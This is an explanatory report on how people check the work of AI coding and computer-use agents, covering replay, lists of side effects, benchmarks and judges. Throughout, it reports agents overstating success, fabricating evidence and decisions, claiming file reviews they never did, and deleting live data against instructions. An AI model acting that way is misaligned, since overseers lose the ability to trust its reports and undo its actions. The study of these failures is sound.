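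Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, is designed for questions about many runs at once. A developer can ask in ordinary language why a new model does worse than an old one, and get a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes comparing failed runs with successful runs of the same task, and grouping failures until each group is specific enough to fix. The analysis alternates between database queries, which select runs and always give the same result for the same data, and reading steps, in which a language model interprets the transcripts. Transluce advises users to review the plan of steps to verify the report, and warns that a step can cite only what it received directly, not the sources behind an earlier step's answer.

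*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied this approach to 8,600 coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted an integration test that it had failed to convert. Its reasoning text mentioned the deletion, but its summary listed the conversion as done. Model judges, using criteria that the team revised by hand, flagged severe overselling of this general kind in 1.8% of sessions from the public SWE-chat collection. That rate is useful to a company choosing which agent to deploy, but a delegator can't use it to determine whether a particular report oversells the work.

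Most of these tools are meant to help developers debug agents. OpenTelemetry introduces its conventions with the example of an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, leaving a developer to work out whether the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts caused the delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues also describe current tracing tools as help for cooperative operators who are debugging failures. Speed and cost are poor guides to whether a report is true. An agent that claims existing bookings are unaffected without checking them finishes sooner and uses fewer tokens than one that checks, so it looks better on charts of speed and cost.

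A better display for a delegator would put each claim in the report beside the calls that support it, and list changes that the report doesn't mention. A language model could draft this display from the trace, but its judgment of the evidence would need checking. Dai and colleagues had three models read records of runs and label which of their own citations rested on something other than the agent's words. All three overestimated the share of citations that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

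## Screenshots, recordings and replay of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent works through the same screens as a person. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) lists the few operations the agent's harness needs: taking screenshots, clicking, typing, scrolling and pressing keys. An agent that has ordered a pizza or filled in a form often has no diff or test output to return, so the delegator relies more on pictures of the screen.

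### What the harness can save

The harness usually takes a screenshot at each step because the model needs one to choose its next action. It can store the image with the action, as in Magentic-UI, where Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe an icon that opens the matching screenshot. The images take up little space, 50 MB for a run of 100 steps at 500 KB each, but reviewing a run takes people a long time. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent roughly 800 hours labelling 1,019 runs as successes or failures. That is about 47 minutes per run, with three people reading each one independently.

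The timing of a screenshot affects what it can prove. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking finished runs that accepts a screenshot taken before an action only as evidence of what the agent meant to do. In the *OSReward* runs, every stored screenshot was taken before the action, so the effect of a click appears one step later. The screenshot stored with a click on "Save" would show the unsaved form. Screenshots also miss anything off screen and error messages that appear and vanish between two screenshots.

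Video records what happens between screenshots. Half an hour at one megabit per second takes up about 225 MB, which is still cheap to store, but watching it at normal speed takes half an hour, and a reviewer can't search it for a word. Like screenshots, it misses anything off screen.

A page snapshot stores the structure of a page as text. The browser tool described in *Codex CLI with Playwright MCP* (Vaughan, 2026) reads the accessibility tree, the description of a page that screen readers use, and labels each element that the agent can act on, such as e5 for a text box. Vaughan estimates that this takes about a quarter of the tokens that screenshots need. The saving was smaller when VeriCUA checked recorded web runs, where it used 178,000 tokens per run with trees and 234,000 with screenshots. With trees it found enough evidence to settle 85% of runs, against 33% with screenshots, but its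 overall accuracy was lower (76.7% against 80.0%). A tree omits most of the visual layout, so a reviewer may not notice that one box covers another. But it can show details that are missing from a screenshot. In one run, the last screen showed cheap shoes, while the tree showed that the agent had used a keyword search instead of the shop's category page, and that the results included shoes above the price limit.

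An action log is the smallest record, at a few kilobytes, and is easy to search. It lists operations such as a click on element 24 or a search for "Detroit apartments". It shows what the agent attempted, but not whether the action worked. Most entries also don't matter to a reviewer. For *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled 96 web runs by hand. Agents took about 12 steps per run on average, and only three of those helped to show how the agent had reached its answer.

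### Three meanings of "replay"

Playing back a video shows the same pixels every time, whatever has happened to the website since.

Session-replay software rebuilds a page from saved data. It saves the page's structure once, then logs each later change with its time. To replay the session, the software applies these changes to the saved page in order. The reviewer can select and search the text, but the buttons generally do nothing because the page's own code isn't running. If the recorder saved only the addresses of images and style files, the rebuilt page can look different once the site replaces those files. Maps and charts that the browser draws as pictures may be missing.

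Running the actions again means sending the logged clicks and keystrokes to the live site. Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, does this to restore the filters, searches and scroll position the agent used. The reviewer gets a working page, but its content may have changed since the agent's run. If the agent correctly chose the cheapest apartment in Detroit on Monday and somebody rents it on Wednesday, a replay on Thursday will make the answer look wrong. If the login has expired, the clicks land on a sign-in page. If the site has added a button, a logged click on "element 24" may hit a different element. Replaying a purchase could also buy the item twice.

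One way around this is to save the machine's complete state. In VeriCUA's tests on Android apps, the harness did this for the simulated phone after each run. Reloading the state took about 15 seconds, and every later check could start from the same point. This works for apps that keep their data on the phone, but the saved state doesn't include data on a remote server, such as a shop's.

Replay can also expose fabricated evidence. Programmer Simon Willison's tool Showboat lets an agent run commands and collect their output and screenshots in a document. Willison (2026), *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, reports that agents sometimes edited the document directly, so it could contain output that no command had produced. Showboat has a command that reruns the document and checks for differences, although Willison is not entirely convinced by its design.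 A mismatch could expose an edited result, but genuine output that includes the current date would also fail to match.

### How accurate pictures mislead

A confirmation page shows what the site displayed, which may differ from what its server stored. In a desktop example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent told to turn on "Do Not Disturb" clicked the switch and reported success. A second agent found nothing decisive in the screenshots, then inspected the live system and found that the task had failed. In one of VeriCUA's Android runs, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. A model that judged the final screenshot passed the run, but the phone's media storage showed that the agent's claim of success was false. VeriCUA settled 45% of the Android runs when it could check only the phone's screens, and 82% when it could also check files and databases, without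 accepting any more failed runs.

Zhang and colleagues point out that links can lose information too. If an agent filters apartments for students and sorts them by price, someone who follows its link may land on the page without those settings. A link to the chosen apartment can confirm its rent but not that it was the cheapest option. To check that, the delegator has to set the filters again, and may correct one of the agent's mistakes without noticing it. In one of their runs, the agent had searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit.

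An agent that picks the screenshot can leave out a failure without altering the image. In the hotel example, after the agent's first edit, a screenshot of a three-night booking would have shown the right price, even though a same-day stay cost nothing. Important mistakes can also be tiny. *OpenComputer* (2026) mentions an agent that typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring ones. The relevant image may also come long before the end of the run. One agent had to find a nearby park, and the map it saw 18 steps before finishing showed a closer park than the one it chose. Two of the three automatic judges that Sun, Yu and colleagues used for comparison passed that run.

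### What current products attach

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, introduced agents with their own virtual desktops in February 2026. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, these agents run the software they have built, click through it, and attach screenshots, videos and references to logs to the pull request. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* promotes these attachments as a way to validate the work "before diving into the diff". Users can also take over the agent's desktop and try the software themselves, which gives them better evidence than the video because they decide what to click.

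Google's Antigravity keeps recordings of browser runs that users can scroll through and play back, in addition to its agent-written walkthroughs, as a Google guide shows. OpenAI's *In-app browser* describes a shared live view in Codex, where the user and the agent see the same rendered page and the user can attach comments to it. Willison had an agent test new web pages using Anthropic's Claude and could see its screenshots while it worked, although the Claude iPhone app did not yet display them.

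A video attached to finished work may be a staged demonstration rather than a recording of the work being done. In Willison (2026), *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*, an agent writes a script of clicks and pauses, and a browser tool performs and films it. Willison's example runs on a demonstration database that the agent created. The script also replaces the browser's clipboard with a simulated one, so the word "Copied" on screen doesn't prove that copying works on a user's computer. But a delegator can read the script, change it and run it again. The script starts its own local server, so its results are less likely to vary than those of a replay on a public website.

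### How well models judge screenshots

Reviewing screenshots takes people so long that developers often have models that can read images do it instead. The table shows how often these models agreed with the reference verdicts and how many failed runs they accepted. The first three rows come from the *VeriCUA* experiments, in which an inexpensive Gemini model saw only the task and the final screenshot. The last two rows come from *OSReward* and show the most accurate of 27 models, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the last five screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning from the whole run.

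| Runs judged | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Android apps | 78.4% | 15.4% |
| Desktop programs | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% | 24.8% |
| *OSReward*, all 1,019 runs | 89.7% | 11.1% |
| *OSReward*, 284 hard runs | 69.7% | 30.3% |

Accuracy makes some of these judges look better than they are. The agent completed only 23.7% of the tasks in scientific software, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.3% of the time. Fewer than half of the runs that the actual judge accepted had succeeded. Rejecting everything would also have matched the best score on the hard *OSReward* runs. The desktop figures probably understate how well the judges did, because the benchmark's own checking programs sometimes fail correct work. About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false acceptances there turned out to be errors by these programs. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk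 and Kosovan, 2025) reported accuracy of at most 73% on another set of 1,260 tasks on Apple computers.

The *OSReward* judges relied heavily on the agent's own words, so a second opinion from such a judge is less independent than it seems. Reducing the five screenshots to three changed accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. That text contains useful facts, such as what the agent typed, but also the agent's claims of success. Across all the models, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one.

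Judges accept fewer failed runs when they examine screenshots more systematically. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that lists the task's requirements, scores every screenshot for its relevance to each one, and then studies the most relevant. On two sets of web runs labelled by people, it accepted 1% and 8% of the failed runs, compared with 45% and 60% for an older judge that received all the screenshots at once. Part of this advantage came from a newer model, since the older judge accepted 10% and 28% of the failed runs when it used the same model. The new judge also rejected almost a third of the successful runs, so a delegator would often have to recheck good work.

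The human annotators also missed failures. When annotators of the second set saw the new judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the judge, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked.

Judging all 1,019 *OSReward* runs with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or about ten cents per run. A person checking one order can afford that, but it is expensive for a company training a model on millions of runs.

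### Private data in recordings

A recording captures whatever is on the screen, including things unrelated to the task. This is riskier when the agent uses the delegator's own accounts. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer explains that Antigravity's browser can have the same logins as the user's normal Chrome, including access to Google Docs. A video of the agent looking up one figure in a document could also show the paragraphs around it. Codex's in-app browser avoids some of this risk because it doesn't support signed-in pages or cookies, but it also can't produce evidence from pages behind a login.

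Sharing a recording can also expose it to people who have no access to the code. Cursor has a setting, off by default, that lets it put screenshots and videos in GitHub pull request descriptions. It stores these files at long, hard-to-guess addresses that anyone with the link can open without logging in. Cursor says the addresses must be public because GitHub's system for displaying images requires it.

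Text records can reveal more than pictures. A password appears as dots in a screenshot, but the action log may contain the characters the agent typed unless the harness removes them. The script for Willison's video relies on a separate file with a login cookie. Anyone who obtains that file might be able to access the account until the cookie expires. Test accounts and invented data avoid most of these problems when the agent is demonstrating new software, but they can't prove that the agent booked a real flight. Blurring the passenger's name for privacy would also hide a booking in the wrong name.

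## Lists of side effects and changed state

Recordings and diffs cover only the part of a system that somebody chose to record or compare. If an agent edits two files in a web project, a diff of those files leaves out any packages it installed. Even a diff of the whole project usually omits them, because version-control software normally ignores the folder that holds them. The diff also won't show changed database rows, sent emails, purchases, new access rights, programs that are still running, or a temporary file of customer names left on the server. The delegator needs a separate list to find these side effects.

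If the agent writes the list of side effects and changed state itself, it is just another part of the agent's report. Software can build the list in several other ways, but each one misses something.

### Ways to build the list

The simplest is to copy the state before the run, copy it again afterwards, and compare the two. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this with replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. They store each service as database tables in which every row has an identifier, or key. A key that appears only in the later copy means an added row, and one that appears only in the earlier copy means a deleted row. The modified rows are the pairs

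{(*x*, *x*′) : key(*x*) = key(*x*′) and *x* ≠ *x*′},

where *x* is the old row and *x*′ the new one. Any change the task did not call for fails the run, except in fields that the benchmark deliberately ignores, such as the time of the last update.

Comparing copies of a system from before and after a run shows only the net change. If an agent gives itself administrator rights, reads the payroll and removes the rights again, the two copies may be identical. On a live system, the comparison also includes changes that customers and staff made during the run. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving each run its own replica, but that doesn't help when the agent works on the real system.

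Using the trace to list every tool call that wrote something avoids both problems. But a tool may return only a success message, without showing other changes (*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, 2026). In an example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, and a trigger (a rule that the database runs automatically when data changes) adds a notification. The tool log therefore shows only one of the two database writes.

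Most databases also keep a transaction log so that they can recover from a crash. The log includes writes made by triggers and writes that the agent later reversed. But each log covers only one database, and if several programs share an account, it can be hard to tell which writes were the agent's. In PostgreSQL, the usual method of turning the log into readable row changes leaves out changes to table structure. By default, it also leaves out most of an edited row's old values, which are needed to undo the edit.

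### Previewing changes

Some software can list changes before making them. Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers and networks, compares the desired setup with the existing one and prints a plan of what it would create, change or destroy. The plan covers only resources that Terraform manages. It marks some values as unknown until Terraform makes the changes, and it doesn't show what a setup script will do on a new server. It can also become outdated if somebody changes a server before Terraform carries out the plan.

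Zhang and colleagues built a system called EffectMatch that runs an agent's command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that becomes permanent only when the software commits it. EffectMatch makes any delayed triggers run, then lists all the writes and compares them with the changes the application approved. If they match, it commits the transaction. Otherwise, it cancels everything. Cancelling can still leave small gaps, such as a skipped invoice number, because databases generally don't rewind their counters.

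Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve customer-service tasks, with deliberate faults such as missing writes and altered values. It rejected all 117 runs that ended in the wrong state. A simpler safeguard, which discarded changes whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 and blocked twelve runs that had reached the right state. However, the researchers had worked out the correct changes for each task in advance, and a delegator who asks an agent to tidy up a customer database rarely has a list of the correct changes.

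Many outside services can't hold a change for inspection. EffectMatch can restrict what it sends to a payment company, but afterwards it can only read what the company makes available. If EffectMatch can't establish everything that changed, it records the outcome as indeterminate and stops any later steps that depend on it. An "indeterminate" label would be useful on any list of side effects, because an empty list can mean either that nothing else changed or that nobody checked.

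### Comparing the report with the changes

A change is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if they can only offset it with another action, such as sending a correction after a wrong email. If neither is possible, it is irreversible.

Suppose the hotel manager asks the agent to find the guests who paid for an extra night in November, correct their bookings, and refund and email them. The agent reports that it backed up the server's files, then corrected, refunded and emailed 14 guests. A technician compares the current database and list of server files with copies saved just before the run. The technician also checks the payment company's records, the mail server, the installed packages and the running programs.

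| Change | Declared | Observed | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking totals corrected | 14 | 14 | Declared and found | Reversible |
| Refund emails sent | 14 | 14 | Declared and found | Compensable |
| Refunds paid | 14 | 13 | 13 declared and found, 1 declared but absent | Compensable |
| File backup made | 1 | 0 | Declared but absent | Reversible, had it happened |
| Guests' loyalty points reduced | 0 | 14 | Found but undeclared | Reversible |
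| Scanned receipts deleted | 0 | 31 | Found but undeclared | Irreversible |
| Spreadsheet package upgraded | 0 | 1 | Found but undeclared | Reversible |
| Program left running | 0 | 1 | Found but undeclared | Reversible |

Of the 43 changes the agent declared, 41 happened, so a manager who checks only the agent's claims will find the report 95% accurate, even though it omits more than half of the 88 changes the technician found. The loyalty points fell because the database recalculates them whenever a booking total changes, so the agent's trace might not mention them. The numbers in the list also matter, because if it had said only "refunds paid", the manager wouldn't know that one guest had an email promising money that never arrived.

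The missing backup is probably the most serious problem, because the manager could have used one to restore the receipts. Whether a change is reversible often depends on what somebody saved beforehand. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's local environment together with the remote services it uses, at chosen points between tool calls. A rollback then restores both to the same point, so the files and the database still match. If a guest has already read an email, a rollback can't undo that.

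Restoring data doesn't always undo what an agent did. In one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), an agent needs a board's approval before it changes a company's systems. If it makes the change without approval, someone can reset the database field, but the agent has still acted without permission. Khurdi counts such changes as irreversible, along with deletions and sent messages that the available tools can't undo.

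### Benchmarks that check the end state

AppWorld is a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including email, shopping and payments. It has 750 tasks and 101 database tables with 370,000 rows, according to *ProST* (2025). It tests the final state instead of requiring particular steps, and also checks for collateral damage, meaning unexpected changes, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*. When AppWorld came out in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 49% of its normal tasks. Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)*, which tracks published scores, lists a best result of 91.2% on the normal test set, from March 2026.

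*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents act as customer-service staff and compared the final database with the correct one. Its successor, τ²-bench, does the same for airline tasks. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, the checker makes the correct tool calls on a fresh database, then compares that database's hash with the hash of the agent's database. It also looks for required text in the agent's messages. A hash can show that two databases differ but not where, so *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, also produces a diff when the hashes don't match.

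Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check whether an agent changed unrelated data. This criticism applies to the telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which check only particular conditions, such as whether the customer's phone service works. An agent could pass them after changing something else, so Claude Opus 4.6's top score of 99.3% on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* is not evidence that the model changed nothing else. The criticism doesn't fit the airline test as OpenRouter describes it, because any unrelated edit to the database would change the hash.

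Scores are lower on the newer banking tasks, in which agents have to find the bank's rules among 698 documents. The best model completed about 25% of them at launch, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. Qwen3.8 Max now has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%. The best of nine models passed 76% of the 224 tasks in *Agent-Diff*, which fails a run for any unexplained change.

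None of these scores measures how often agents cause collateral damage. An airline run can fail because the agent changed the wrong booking or because it told the customer the wrong total. An agent that does nothing passes some tasks, because the right answer is to refuse the request. The verdicts can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and disagreed with 92 verdicts (18.5%).

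Khurdi measured damage separately from success by comparing the whole database before and after each run. On the task that required a board's approval, three models caused damage in 20 runs, and the benchmark's original checks passed 18 of those. The checks tested whether the agent had reopened an incident and left the change request's status alone, but in the 18 runs it had edited other fields, such as the description. In 12 of 16 runs, another model made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused.

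The damage was also unpredictable. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no model caused damage every time it ran a given task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run of that task would have shown no damage 84% of the time. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work. But the variation between runs is a good reason to list side effects after every run, even when the agent has done the same job without damage before.

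### When agents deleted real data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code, but it deleted his live database and made up data, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

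The agent did delete the data, but it also reported destroying saved versions that still existed. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. He could have checked the claim against Replit's documentation, which, according to The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The OECD entry still refers to permanent data loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode for the agent.

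Later cases have come mainly from press reports, which can't show how often such losses happen. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the deletions to a directory junction, a Windows folder that leads to another folder. A list of changes that used the apparent folder names could have made these deletions look like harmless changes to the test copy.

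Cross also describes how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude that November to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because the file-storage service Dropbox kept older versions that Claude couldn't reach.

An accurate report doesn't make a loss easier to reverse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database it had mistaken for a test one. The agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame, but backups restored only part of the data.

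## False claims in agents' reports, measured against their logs

To measure how often agents misreport their work, researchers split a report into separate claims, compare each claim with the relevant trace entries, and mark it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the trace neither establishes nor contradicts it.

The table gives an example of each. The supported claim comes from Zhang's study for Transluce, and the other two come from Yang and colleagues.

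| Claim in the report | What the trace contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 tests pass, with 8 deselected | Test output with 256 passes and 8 deselected tests | Supported |
| The agent added a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button | The agent imported the tooltip code but never added it to the button | Contradicted |
| A formatting check came back "All clean" | One line of output: 236 files checked, no fixes applied | Unsupported |

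In the formatting example, a later check found an error. The program can print that line even when it finds errors, so the line proved only that the check had run.

Researchers score a careless mistake and a deliberate lie the same way, so they don't have to judge whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. They do have to decide how much support a claim needs. Yang and colleagues don't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test, but under Zhang's criteria, reporting something as working without ever trying it is enough. Zhang also accepts a caveat only if it names the specific gap, so inviting the user to report any problems doesn't excuse a claim that untested software works.

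### Reviews with unread files

Agents misreport their work even when nothing goes wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long but feasible file reviews and checked which files they had read. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing a company's cloud configuration (100 files)
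- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- planning a software team's next block of work from its backlog (519 files)

Each set of files contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. The agent's instructions were to explain how it had scoped its review. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, and four open-weight models (which anyone can download) ran in Claude Code. Each task's files were short enough for any of the commercial models to process at once. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

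Software checked the traces and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. For runs with untouched files, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of those files and judged whether the report falsely claimed a full review, didn't mention that files were untouched, or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues repeated this judgment eight times per report, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the reports, which shows that the verdicts were consistent but not that they were correct.

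| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim of full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
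| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |
| All | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80.4% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report misled the reader through a false claim or an omission. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 was much more honest, reporting that it had read 74 proofs line by line and naming a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

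More than half of the agents' claims of a full review were false. Of these claims, 409 were false and at most 366 were true, because only 366 runs touched every file.

The false claims also hid missed defects. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it had touched every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. These comparisons partly reflect the mix of tasks, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to find. Whether the agent had read the relevant lines made a far bigger difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 1.8% of the others.

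Some harnesses let an agent divide its work among subagents. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 to 195, and agents reported 69.6% of the defects instead of 49.9%. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The Claude models accounted for most of the increase, since the GPT models were already above 90%. A delegator would still be better off with subagents, because the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183. The higher share also doesn't prove that subagents make reports less honest, as the reviews that stayed incomplete may have differed from those that subagents helped to finish.

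One objection is that a good reviewer doesn't always read everything, since someone planning a team's work might reasonably search for urgent items and skip the rest. Smyth and colleagues allow for this by counting a file as read if the agent read even one line of it, so partial reading of such a file never makes a report an overclaim. An agent can also search selectively and still count as honest if it explains that it did so. This answers the objection well for the 409 reports that claimed a full reading, but less well for the 213 that only failed to mention the unread files, although the instructions had asked about scope.

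The 67.9% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Claims in everyday coding sessions

Yang and colleagues took their reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of real coding sessions. To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they looked for cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories.

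| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again for all serious findings. The search page still asked for only 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The tooltip and formatting claims above |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained missing output by claiming that a program prints no closing message in trial runs. The user had a trial run that contained the message. |
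| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the agent made the fix. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The shares probably overrepresent errors that users easily notice. People find out that a feature doesn't work when they try it, but they may never learn that an agent gave the wrong reason for a fault.

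Resolving a false claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pulled the averages up. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

In a separate random sample of reports, drawn whether or not anyone had complained, 37% had at least one false or unsupported claim. Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim and 100 had several.

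Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to automatically check a report against the trace up to that point. It picks out the claims it can check and compares each one with the records, using the four categories as a guide. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence for that verdict. As a baseline, the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

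| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. In one report, FaithDetector correctly flagged a claim of "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button. It was too strict in another case, flagging a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent never looked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it. The test covered 2,356 claims that human annotators had already identified and labelled, so it excludes any false claims they overlooked. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with the detector's help.

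Zhang found overselling in 34.7% of sessions from the same collection. This is close to the rate in Yang and colleagues' sample, although they counted reports rather than sessions. The overselling was severe in only 1.8% of sessions. Zhang classed a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant (for example, its reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false) or if the consequences were serious (for example, untested code went live). Intent could therefore make an overclaim more severe, but unintentional overclaims also counted. To reduce false alarms, a second model argued against every severe verdict.

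In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a mild case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. Only 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions contained overselling, and 0.1% were severe, so the rate seems to depend heavily on who uses the agents and for what.

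Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a language model search 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that led the user to object or correct the agent. Of the 16,118 breakdowns it found, 22.58% (about 3,640) involved inaccurate self-reporting. A session can contain more than one such case, so at most 18% of sessions included inaccurate self-reporting that the user objected to or corrected.

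The share of breakdowns that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of breakdowns fell, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. Part of the rise may also be due to a shift towards command-line agents, where false reports made up 26.7% of breakdowns, compared with 20.4% for agents inside code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either group.

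### Claims of success after failure

Researchers can also check a report against the final state of a benchmark task instead of the trace. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this for 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench. The agents failed 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (35.6%) the closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund. Advani identified these messages by their wording and the failure of the whole task, so some may have accurately described one action in a task that failed for another reason.

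The rate of false claims was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system, which may discourage or prevent false claims. Advani cautions that one set of tasks with this feature isn't enough to establish the cause. In the failed AppWorld runs where the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, the verdict was success 75.8% of the time, but those runs used models from the time of GPT-4o.

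Confident closing messages also misled the language models that Advani used as judges. Given one false success and one real one, guessing would pick out the false one 50% of the time. On τ²-bench, no combination of five judges and several sets of instructions did better than 65%, while a simple program that learned from the frequency of words and word pairs reached 83%. FaithDetector had better results than the judges, perhaps partly because it checks one claim at a time against the records, whereas they had to decide whether the whole task was complete. It also uses a newer model.

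In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, 200 tasks that couldn't be completed because tools were broken or files were missing or irrelevant. When agents couldn't open the file they needed, they failed to report this in an average of 62.5% of cases, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the user asked for a document that didn't exist, agents made a fake one without disclosing it in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the report make the work look more successful than the trace shows.

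### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
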